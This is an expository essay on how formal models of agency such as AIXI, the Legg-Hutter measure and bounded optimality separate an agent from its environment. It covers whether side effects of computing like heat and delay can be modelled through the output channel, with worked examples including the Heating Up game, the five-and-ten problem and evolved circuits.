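# Output channels and internal resource use in formal models of agency

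## How formal models separate an agent from its environment

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is something that acts in an environment, such as a person, a robot, a company, or a trading program. Formal models usually describe the agent and the environment separately and connect them only through signals. The environment sends the agent a percept, the agent sends back an action, and the exchange repeats. The set of actions a model allows is the agent's output channel, which in most models is the only way the agent can affect anything.

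Real agents also affect their environment in ways other than through their chosen actions. A computer working out its next move draws power, warms the air, takes time during which the environment changes, and holds data in memory that others may be able to read. Two programs that send identical actions can therefore bring about different outcomes. A modeller who wants to account for such an effect can try to keep the agent separate from its environment by treating the effect as another action or subtracting a penalty for it from the payoff. Otherwise, she has to drop the separation and treat the agent as part of its environment, made of the same material and computed by it. Researchers call such an agent an embedded agent. The main question here is which effects a modeller can account for while keeping the separation and which force her to embed the agent. Answering it requires a fairly exact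 picture of the standard model.

### The loop

The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* illustrates the loop between agent and environment with a household program that orders toilet paper. Each day's percept is the current price and the amount in stock, and each day's action is the number of rolls to order. The program's history is everything it has received and sent so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns a next action to every possible history. The agent controls only the order it sends, and the environment determines the result. An order for 12 rolls does not guarantee that 12 rolls arrive, since the shop may have run out.

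Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents which learn from rewards, adds a number called the reward to each percept. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

Suppose an agent controls a heater in a room at 18 degrees. At each step it can choose "heat", which raises the temperature by 2 degrees, or "off", which lets it fall by 1. Each percept contains the new temperature and a reward. The reward is 1 if the temperature is between 19 and 21 with the heater off, 0.8 if it is in that range with the heater on, and 0 otherwise.

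At step 1 the history is empty. The agent sends "heat", the room warms to 20, and the environment returns the percept (20, 0.8). At step 2 the history contains "heat" and (20, 0.8). The agent sends "off", the room cools to 19, and the percept is (19, 1). The total reward is 1.8. There are only four possible sequences of two actions, and the other three yield 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so anyone who knows the room's rules can find the best policy by listing all four.

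### Policies and the programs that compute them

One policy that behaves this way is "heat if there is no reading yet or the last reading was below 20, otherwise off". A program can compute it with a single comparison. Another program could simulate the room thousands of steps ahead, compare millions of plans, and send the same actions.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the distinction a precise form. Their agent function *f* maps the percepts received up to time *t* to an action. It is a purely abstract object. An agent program is a piece of code that runs on a particular machine and implements such a function, and many programs can implement the same one. They then define the environment by a transition function:

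$$X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))$$

Here *X*(*t*) is the state of the environment at time *t* and *A*(*t*) is the agent's action. In the model, the agent affects the environment only through this action, so two programs that implement the same agent function produce the same sequence of states, however differently they work inside. In the heater example, the computer that runs the enormous simulation might well stand in the room and warm it by a degree, but the transition function has no argument for the heat the computer gives off.

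Russell and Subramanian's agent function specifies an output at every instant, and that output may be a null action while the agent is still computing. A slow program and a fast one can therefore implement different agent functions, because the slow one outputs null actions for longer. With a fine enough time step, a modeller can represent at least some effects of computation in the output channel.

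### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

The heater's agent knew the rules of its room, but most agents don't know the rules of their environment. The best-known formal treatment of that case is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share two tapes, one carrying actions from agent to environment and the other carrying percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other machine can't access.

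Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice of action at step *k* in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so shorter programs count for more. *U* is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that, when run on *U* with the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*m*</sub> as input, print exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* in question. Because the early part of that sequence has already happened, this excludes every program that contradicts the history. The square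 bracket adds up the rewards from the present step *k* to the last step *m*. The remaining sums run over the possible future percepts, each "max" picks the best action at a later step, and "arg max" returns the action to take now.

To apply the equation to the heater, suppose there are only two candidate programs instead of the infinitely many that AIXI considers. The first takes 10 bits and represents the room described earlier. The second takes 12 bits and represents a room with the wires swapped, so that "off" runs the heater and "heat" stops it. The weights are 2<sup>−10</sup> and 2<sup>−12</sup>, a ratio of four to one, so they scale to 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent starts with "heat", it earns 1.8 over two steps in the normal room. In the miswired room, it sees the temperature drop to 17, learns which room it is in, and earns 0.8 at the second step. The expected total is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2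 × 0.8 = 1.6. The same calculation for "off" gives 1.0, so the agent sends "heat".

In the expression *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>*m*</sub>), the agent's output channel is the list of actions *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>*m*</sub>. The environment program *q* receives only this list. It does not receive the agent's code, the number of steps the agent computed, or the contents of its work tape.

The same restriction carries over to the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built from this framework:

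$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The score Υ (upsilon) of a policy π is a weighted sum over environments. Each environment μ gives the probability of the next percept for any history, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the expected total reward of π in μ. The weight of μ decreases with its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments again weigh more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it does well in one rather complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. AIXI gets the highest possible score, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI.

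The measure scores policies, and Legg and Hutter explicitly leave open how an agent arrives at its actions. The policy π could be an algorithm, an incomputable function or a human pressing buttons. Several earlier definitions of intelligence had mentioned limited resources, an addition Legg and Hutter call "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are unavoidable, a definition need not mention them, and if they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny intelligence to a vastly more powerful machine just because it used more computation. They add that we would not rate a rat with human abilities above a human just because its brain is smaller. This is a decent argument about what "intelligence" means, but it does not address the possibility that computing changes what happens in the environment, in which case *V* would depend on more than the policy.

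### What the loop assumes without saying so

The two-tape picture includes several assumptions about computing that are not written in the equations. One is that computing takes no environment time. The index *k* counts exchanges, and the environment's machine waits for the agent to write its action, so the environment does not change however long the agent computes between actions. Computing also has no direct effect on the reward, because the environment produces the reward from the actions alone. Nobody can observe the computing, since the work tapes are private.

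The last assumption is that nothing can alter the agent's machinery. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it. Models that separate agent and environment in this way are called dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind and matter.

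Hutter had already noticed some of the difficulty in 2003, in a passage on robots. A robot whose battery runs out stops working and receives no more reward, perhaps before it has had time to learn about batteries. The agent-environment loop can represent this with an environment that returns zero reward whatever the agent sends. A damaged processor that keeps sending actions, only worse ones, is harder to represent because AIXI's equation maximizes over actions at every future step. The agent therefore plans as though it will go on choosing the best action whatever happens to its hardware.

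AIXI-*tl* is a version of AIXI with a time limit, so one might expect it to repair at least the first assumption. AIXI itself is uncomputable, and Hutter designed AIXI-*tl* as a substitute that a computer could in principle run. It first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps each program of at most *l* bits that it finds proved never to overstate the reward it can expect. In every cycle it runs each of these programs for up to *t* steps, receives an action and an estimate of future reward from each, and sends the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no program within the same limits, if its estimates have a short enough proof, can justify a higher estimate than AIXI-*tl* does. After a very long set-up, AIXI-*tl* needs computing time of order 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t* per cycle, where the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup> for programs of 100 bits.

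In AIXI-*tl*, computation time is a setting that the designer chooses from outside the modelled world. The environment does not change while the agent computes, whether the agent takes one step or all 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t*, so an agent would earn no extra reward for halving its computation.

Limiting an agent's computation does not put the agent into the world it reasons about. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) describes a predictor that considers only environments that run for at most *t* steps per turn. To consider them all, the predictor must itself run for more than *t* steps. Any world that contains the predictor must run for at least as long, so the predictor assigns zero probability to every world in which it exists. Soares gives AIXI-*tl* as an example, but the objection better fits the time-limited mixture of environments that Hutter discusses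 while developing AIXI-*tl*, because AIXI-*tl* itself limits candidate policies instead.

### What the separation made provable

These omissions were deliberate. Hutter started from the idea that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not tell anyone how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody had stated those problems precisely. He wanted to define the problem first, so he separated how much an agent must observe before it acts well from how long it must calculate. He counts this separation among the theory's key insights.

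His example is an encrypted message. If AIXI has the message and the public key, it needs almost no further data to learn the decryption rule, because a short program can describe that rule. The program would have to factor an enormous number, which might take longer than anyone could wait, but AIXI does not take running time into account.

Because he set aside the limits of computation, Hutter could prove results about AIXI. For any computable environment, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities as the history grows. In many classes of environment where some general policy can approach the best possible average reward, a Bayesian agent of AIXI's type does too. He also showed why no policy can do this in every environment. Suppose that in one world, one first action leads to maximum reward forever and another leads to no reward forever, and that a second world swaps the two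 actions. Any policy that does perfectly in one world gets nothing in the other. Hutter also proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. This result now seems less significant, because Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that the same is true of every policy.

The convergence result requires the true environment to be among the programs that AIXI considers. An agent that stands outside its world and has unlimited computing power can meet that condition, but not if the world contains something as powerful as the agent. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

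### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is an agent that AIXI describes well. He is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game.

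Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no function into which she can feed alternative actions, since whichever action she takes is just one more fact about the world that contains her. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like her:

- they do not have well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
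- they consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

The features depend on one another. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts that she can change. Because the world is much larger than she is, it may contain a second copy of her, which is one way her output channel can stop being well defined. If two robots with the same code and the same experiences face the same choice, they choose the same action. Whether Emmy's output is one robot's movement or both depends on where someone draws the boundary around "Emmy", and the physics does not determine that boundary.

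Soares points out that the Legg–Hutter measure has no definite value where the universe does not divide cleanly into agent and environment, or their interactions into input and output. He illustrates this with a small game about an overheating agent. Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts to rebuild AIXI as an embedded agent but regard none of them as a finished theory. Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI as both an inspiration and a contrast. They feel that they understand Alexei, their example of an agent separate from its environment, and would like to understand Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, equally well.

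## The argument that computing is itself an influence

Soares uses the Heating Up game to show that an agent's computing can determine what it earns. The agent faces a box of ten prizes and can take one of two actions. P takes a single prize, which is all the box's designers meant any agent to get. X cracks the box open and takes all ten. To carry out X, the agent must first reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a known scrambling function turns into a given string. The function is quick to run, but finding such an input generally means trying an enormous number of candidates. The box also has a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and all the prizes.

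An agent that stays cool therefore earns 1 for P and 10 for X, and an agent that overheats earns 0 whatever it does.

Soares claims that no combination of agent and environment that the Legg–Hutter measure allows can express this game. The obstacle is that the environment receives only the agent's actions. The size of the prizes is not an obstacle, because dividing every prize by ten keeps the total reward within the measure's limit of 1.

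### Same action, different reward

Soares asserts this without proving it, but comparing two programs proves it. The first sends P immediately. The second reverses the hash, discards the answer, and then sends P. Reversing the hash heats the computer, so the second program gets a reward of 0 while the first gets 1. An environment that receives only actions must give both programs the same reward, so that reward is wrong for at least one of them. Making the environment random doesn't help, because both programs would still have the same chance of each reward.

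The outputs could be said to differ, because the busy program takes longer. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, it sends null actions while it works, and an environment with a fine enough clock could respond to the delay. But a timer could keep the idle program in a low-power state for exactly as long as the busy program works, and then have it send P. The outputs would then match at every instant, and the temperatures would still differ.

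X has the same problem. A program that already holds the answer to the hash in memory, perhaps because its programmer worked it out last winter on another machine, can send X without getting hot. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy leaves out this kind of saving, where an agent does a computation once and reuses the result. On a computer that overheats whenever it reverses the hash, the possibilities look like this:

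| Program | Action sent | Temperature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then sends P | P | cool | 1 |
| Reverses the hash, then sends P | P | hot | 0 |
| Reads the answer from memory, then sends X | X | cool | 10 |
| Reverses the hash, then sends X | X | hot | 0 |

The model cannot represent the game because the heat depends on how the agent arrives at its action. Soares's wording is slightly misleading here, since he says that the heat depends on which action the agent chooses. If it depended only on that, an ordinary environment could represent the game by returning 1 for P and 0 for X. Soares comes closer when he asks whether a clever agent could compute X without getting too hot, and answers that it depends on the environment and the agent's hardware.

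### Attempts to repair the model

The proof depends on which actions the model allows, so the obvious repair is to allow more of them. Each action becomes a pair, such as (P, cool) or (X, hot). The environment returns 1 for (P, cool), 10 for (X, cool), and 0 for any pair that contains "hot". The model now gives the correct reward for every row of the table, and reward is again a function of output.

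Treating the computer's temperature as part of the action works for grading a program but not for recommending an action. To grade a program on a particular computer, someone can run it, read the thermometer, and pass both the output and the temperature to the environment. But AIXI assumes that the agent can send any action on the list, so it recommends the best pair, (X, cool). If the agent doesn't have the answer in memory and its computer runs hot, no program it could run will produce that pair, because finding X heats the computer.

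To remove the pairs that the agent can't produce, the modeller would have to go through the programs the agent's machine can run and check how hot each one makes it. She would then be choosing among programs, and the action is only one of the things a program produces.

Another repair keeps the same actions but accounts for the heat in the environment's rewards. If a particular agent always overheats when it works out X, the environment can return 1 for P and 0 for X, which correctly recommends P for that agent but not for others. The agent with the answer in memory should get 10 for X but gets 0, and the program that reverses the hash before sending P should get 0 but gets 1. Legg and Hutter's measure scores all agents against one common set of environments, so it doesn't allow an environment tailored to one agent. Even for that agent, the rewards are correct on only one computer, because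 the same code might trip the thermometer on a laptop with a dusty fan and stay well below the limit on a water-cooled server.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, makes a more general version of this complaint. He writes *f*<sub>1</sub> for a piece of software, *f*<sub>2</sub> for whatever interprets it, and *f*<sub>3</sub> for the world in which it pursues its goals. The software's performance depends on *f*<sub>3</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>)), so a claim about *f*<sub>1</sub> alone is "subjective", because it changes with the interpreter. His evidence is an earlier result, unrelated to heat, that AIXI is the highest-scoring policy only if it uses the same universal Turing machine as the measure that scores it. Bennett admits that his notation is very informal, but it describes the problem with the hard-coded environment well, since that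 environment includes a fact about *f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>) as if it were a fact about the world.

A modeller might instead subtract a penalty for computing from the reward, as *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) does for a solar-panel controller whose computing uses electricity it could have exported. In the Heating Up game, the penalty would have to jump from zero to the full value of the prize at the temperature where the box destroys itself.

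The remaining option is to give the environment the agent's program and a description of its computer as inputs. The environment can then compute how hot the agent gets and return the right reward for every row of the table and for any other agent. But the agent's work tape is then no longer private, and the agent and environment are no longer separate.

AIXI's planning method also stops working, because "send X" has no definite total reward until someone specifies which program sends it. Soares concludes that one has to locate the agent inside the environment and then score it by what it "could have done", but he leaves open how to do either. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts with the agent inside the environment, which is a computation that simulates the agent.

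### Changing the action and changing its result

The claim that computing influences the world can mean two things. Computing can change which action an agent sends. For example, a chess program often finds a better move in a minute of searching than in a second. Computing can also change what happens once the action is fixed, as in the Heating Up game.

The standard model can handle the chess program. With a minute to search, the program computes a different policy from the one it computes with a second, and the model scores the two policies separately. A case is like the Heating Up game rather than chess if varying the computing while holding the output fixed changes the result.

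This test is useful because some of the strangest effects of computing resemble chess. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant work through in detail, an agent can take a five- or ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. The agent has its own source code and that of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

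With a short search the agent finds no such proof and takes the ten. With a long enough search it always takes the five.

The reasoning looks circular but is valid. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". Suppose the agent's proof system can prove S. A long enough search will find the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take 5. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes 5 and gets 5. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take 10. So if S is provable, S is true.

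This argument can also be carried out inside the proof system. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and it had been a worry for some years. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) constructed an agent that goes wrong when a malicious proof searcher gives it a valid but spurious proof, and credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger.

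Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the five dollars when it finds a proof and the ten by default. An agent that looks for any proof about both actions, shortest first, and then takes the better action will get the ten dollars in this universe. But spurious proofs can be short too. In a universe that pays the same but is harder to predict, the genuine proof is longer while the spurious one is hardly any longer, so the agent may take the five again.

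Making the agent a little unsure what it will do often fails as well. Suppose it is confident that it will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines that its circuits are damaged and that other bad things follow from the damage, so it goes left.

In all these variants, though, the reward depends only on the output. An agent that takes the ten dollars after a million steps of calculation gets the same reward as one that takes it immediately. The five-and-ten problem gives a reason to treat the agent as part of its environment, because the problem arises when the agent reasons about its own code. But that reason concerns how such an agent should think about actions it won't take, and it isn't evidence that computing affects the world except through the action.

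### Circuits that relied on unmodelled physics

The Heating Up game is invented, so it can't show that real machines influence things by routes their designers left out. Two experiments with evolved electronics provide some evidence that they do.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, had a computer search for a circuit design and test every candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user can set by writing bits to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this couldn't be done, because the circuit had no clock or off-chip components to time the tones, and one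 cycle of either tone lasts about 100,000 times as long as the few nanoseconds a signal takes to pass through a cell.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which breeds each generation of candidates from the better ones in the previous generation, with random changes. It began with 50 random strings of bits, none of which showed any ability at the task. Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone, and its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. After 220 generations, the best circuit was basically copying its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The run took two to three weeks.

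Thompson then tested which cells the final circuit needed. He froze cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm, until he could freeze no more. By his count, the circuit worked with only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used its result as an input. Thompson suggests that these cells affected others nearby through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

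The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees or cooled it to 23.5 degrees, the circuit's output began to flicker. When he loaded the same design into a different corner of the chip, its score dropped by about 7 percent.

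What this experiment shows about output channels depends on where one draws the boundary. If the boundary encloses the whole circuit, the unconnected cells affected the output by changing the voltage at the output pin, so they are comparable to the chess program's extra search. If it encloses a single cell, the output channel is the set of wires leading out of that cell. On the chip's logic diagram, an unconnected cell's calculation is as private as AIXI's work tape because no other cell uses the result, but freezing the cell still changed what the rest of the circuit did.

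The other experiment set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches and had a genetic algorithm search for a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz without capacitors, the usual timing component. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with frequencies within 1 percent of the target. The successful circuits were hard to explain. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the hardware did not oscillate.

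Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In earlier experiments by Layzell, circuits had used the measuring oscilloscope as part of their wiring and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

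The radio signal was an unmodelled input, while the Heating Up game is about an unmodelled output. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, rules out both for a Cartesian agent, since "nothing else can cross" the border besides sensory information and motor outputs. The same radio waves were an unmodelled output of the nearby computers, which affected the circuit as they ran. Bird and Layzell do not report whether the waves changed with the program a computer was running, so the experiment does not show that two programs with identical outputs would have affected the circuit differently.

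### When the effect is too small to matter

Most of the time a modeller can ignore the physical side effects of computing. Thompson notes that digital designers have to avoid many of the arrangements his search was free to use, because otherwise digital logic would no longer describe the chip correctly. Ordinary computers have been designed under this restriction for decades. Two programs that print the same answer on one will usually leave the rest of the world in much the same state, apart from a small difference in the heat given off. Every model leaves out small effects, and it would be odd to give up a useful model because it leaves out this one.

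I think this is right about most programs, but it doesn't follow that a modeller can judge the matter by the size of the effect.

The heater from the earlier example receives reward only while the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. If its computer warms the room by an extra 1 degree at each step, the temperature goes from 18 to 21 and stays there, and the total reward is 1.8, the same as before. If the computer adds 1.5 degrees instead, the room reaches 21.5 and then 22, and the total reward is 0.

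An effect that is negligible in a typical design can matter once a search selects for results. Few random circuits would work as a radio, but in Bird and Layzell's experiment the ones that did scored well, so the evolutionary algorithm kept them. Bird and Layzell conclude that unconstrained evolution on real hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". This applies to searches that test candidates on physical machines. A planner that only compares actions inside a model without heat will never find a plan that uses heat, although the heat it produces may still ruin the plan it picks.

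Engineers can respond by making the separation more reliable. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly. He did not think this was certain to work, because no one can test a circuit under every combination of conditions. The method also assumes that the surroundings do not respond to what the circuit is doing. That assumption fails in the Heating Up game, where the box's designers included a thermometer specifically to catch agents trying to break the hash.

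## Time: the environment changes while the agent computes

In the Heating Up game, every repair that kept the agent and its environment separate failed to account for the heat from computing. Delay is a more familiar effect of computing, and a modeller can represent it without giving up the output channel. She only has to let the environment change while the agent computes.

Suppose the heater's program needs a full step to compute its first action, and sending nothing has the same effect as sending "off". While the program computes, the room cools from 18 to 17 degrees and the reward is 0. The program then sends "heat", the room warms to 19, and the reward is 0.8. A program that answered immediately earned 1.8 over the same two steps, so the one-step delay reduces the total reward by 1.0.

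This loss can't occur in Hutter's model, where the environment waits for the agent. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, point out that an agent in that model can't tell whether its latest percept took a second or a billion years to produce. They instead model the agent and environment as two connected Moore machines, finite machines that each read and emit one symbol per cycle. The agent can still spend many cycles on a calculation, but the environment receives some output in each of them. An agent can therefore raise its score by learning to find the same action sooner, whereas in Hutter's model it can do so only by finding a better action.

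### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian had already built a fuller theory around a running clock in 1995. It starts with a machine *M*. In one time step, *M* executes a limited number of instructions of a program *l*. It takes the program's internal state *I*(*t*) and the current percept *O*(*t*), and produces a new internal state and an action:

$$\langle I(t+1), A(t)\rangle = M(l, I(t), O(t))$$

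While a program is still computing, it sends a null action or repeats its last action. The set *L*<sub>*M*</sub> contains every program that *M* can run.

Running a program *l* on a machine *M* against every possible sequence of percepts gives a policy, written Agent(*l*, *M*). The same program can produce a different policy on a faster machine, because the agent acts sooner. A policy is feasible for *M* if some program in *L*<sub>*M*</sub> produces it. Feasibility is stricter than computability, which only requires a program that eventually gives the right output.

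Next comes the value of a program. A utility function *U* scores whole histories of the environment, and "effects" stands for the history that a policy brings about in an environment *E*:

$$V(l, M, E) = U(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E))$$

A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face averages this value over a class of environments **E**, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average:

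$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Chess shows why the maximization runs over programs. The best policy plays perfectly and never runs out of time, but no program on a personal computer can produce it. A program that searched every game to the end would find the right moves if it had enough time, but it would lose on time long before making one. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, and at least one of those that play legal chess has the best expected score under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian do not identify one.

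### Sorting mail against the clock

Restricting programs to sequences of ready-made rules makes it possible to identify a bounded-optimal one. Each rule takes a known time to run and recommends an action of known quality, meaning the expected reward for taking that action at the start. The machine runs the rules in order and, when time is up, outputs the highest-quality action recommended by the rules it has finished.

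With a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus *c* times its run time. With a random deadline, a sequence of rules can do better than any single rule, because a quick rule gives the agent an answer to use if the deadline arrives before a slower rule finishes.

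Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Run in that order, the rules finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, giving a quality of 0.2, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, giving a quality of 0.5. The sequence's expected quality is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 7-second rule alone finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected quality is 0.21. The 5-second rule alone also has an expected quality of 0.25, so a sequence isn't always better than a single rule.

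Russell and Subramanian applied this to a simulated machine that reads zip codes and must send each letter to a bin or reject it before the next one arrives. The machine earns 1 for each correctly sorted letter and 0 for each misrouted one. It can use any of 40 neural networks, which take between 1 and 40 seconds to run. A network that runs for *t* seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−0.9*t*</sup>, which is 59 percent after one second, 83 percent after two and 99 percent after five.

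They compared the bounded-optimal sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. Each rule picks the network that finishes in time for a set share of letters, one for 50 percent of letters and the other for 90 percent. Every program could fall back on rejecting the letter. The sequence and the best single network both performed best at around 6 letters a minute, where the sequence earned about 7 percent more than the single network. In another test, the sequence's lead grew when they made the gaps between letters more variable while keeping the average gap at 20 seconds.

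The 7 percent gain is modest and depends on an assumed accuracy curve, but it came from ordering the computation better, without extra hardware. The score depended only on which bin the machine chose and when, so all of the benefit came through the output channel.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

The exact best program may change whenever someone buys a slightly faster machine. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary algorithms, and they usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian adapt this to agents. Let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*, **E**) be the lowest value that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n* in the class. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*<sub>0</sub>,

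$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, or given *k* times the memory. The program may need this better hardware to match its rivals, but the same *k* is enough against all of them in every sufficiently complex environment. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the environment would keep changing during the extra time.

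The definition is lenient, since *k* could be a million, and Russell and Subramanian accept that an enormous *k* would make the result uninteresting. This leniency lets them build a single program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a whole family of time pressures. The program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing for the first deadline, runs the 2-second rule for each of the next two, and then runs the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it has a result of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The sequence worth 0.25 on the original machine takes 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5.

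The factor of four comes from the doubling. For any deadline *t*, the next deadline on the list is less than 2*t*, and the programs for all deadlines up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total. To know when to stop, the agent still needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a quality threshold.

### Whether to think for another step

An agent can also decide while it is running whether more computing is worthwhile. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a way to do this in 1991, which Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, set out in detail. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one it would take if it stopped now. A computation *S* might lead it to a better action but delays whatever it does. The net value of the computation is

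$$V(S) = \Delta(S) - TC(|S|)$$

where Δ(*S*) is the expected gain from the revised choice, |*S*| is the computation's length, and *TC* is the cost of a delay of that length. The agent performs the computation with the highest expected net value, repeats this until no computation has a positive one, and then acts.

In Schut and Wooldridge's example, a chief executive can adopt an unpopular policy now or first run a simulation that takes a week. Treating the delay as the simulation's only drawback assumes that whatever happens outside the agent that week would have happened without the simulation too. The Heating Up game violates this assumption.

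In a simple model from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), an agent chooses between option A, which succeeds half the time, and option B, whose unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A success has a utility of 1. Before choosing, the agent can run simulations of B, each of which succeeds at B's true rate. Suppose each simulation causes a delay that lowers the agent's utility by 0.05.

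At the start, both options are worth 0.5. If a simulation succeeds, B's expected success rate rises to 2/3 and the agent should take B. If it fails, the rate drops to 1/3 and the agent should take A. The two results are equally likely, so the choice is worth ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 0.583 after one simulation. The gain of 0.083 is more than the 0.05 deducted for running the simulation, so the agent should run it.

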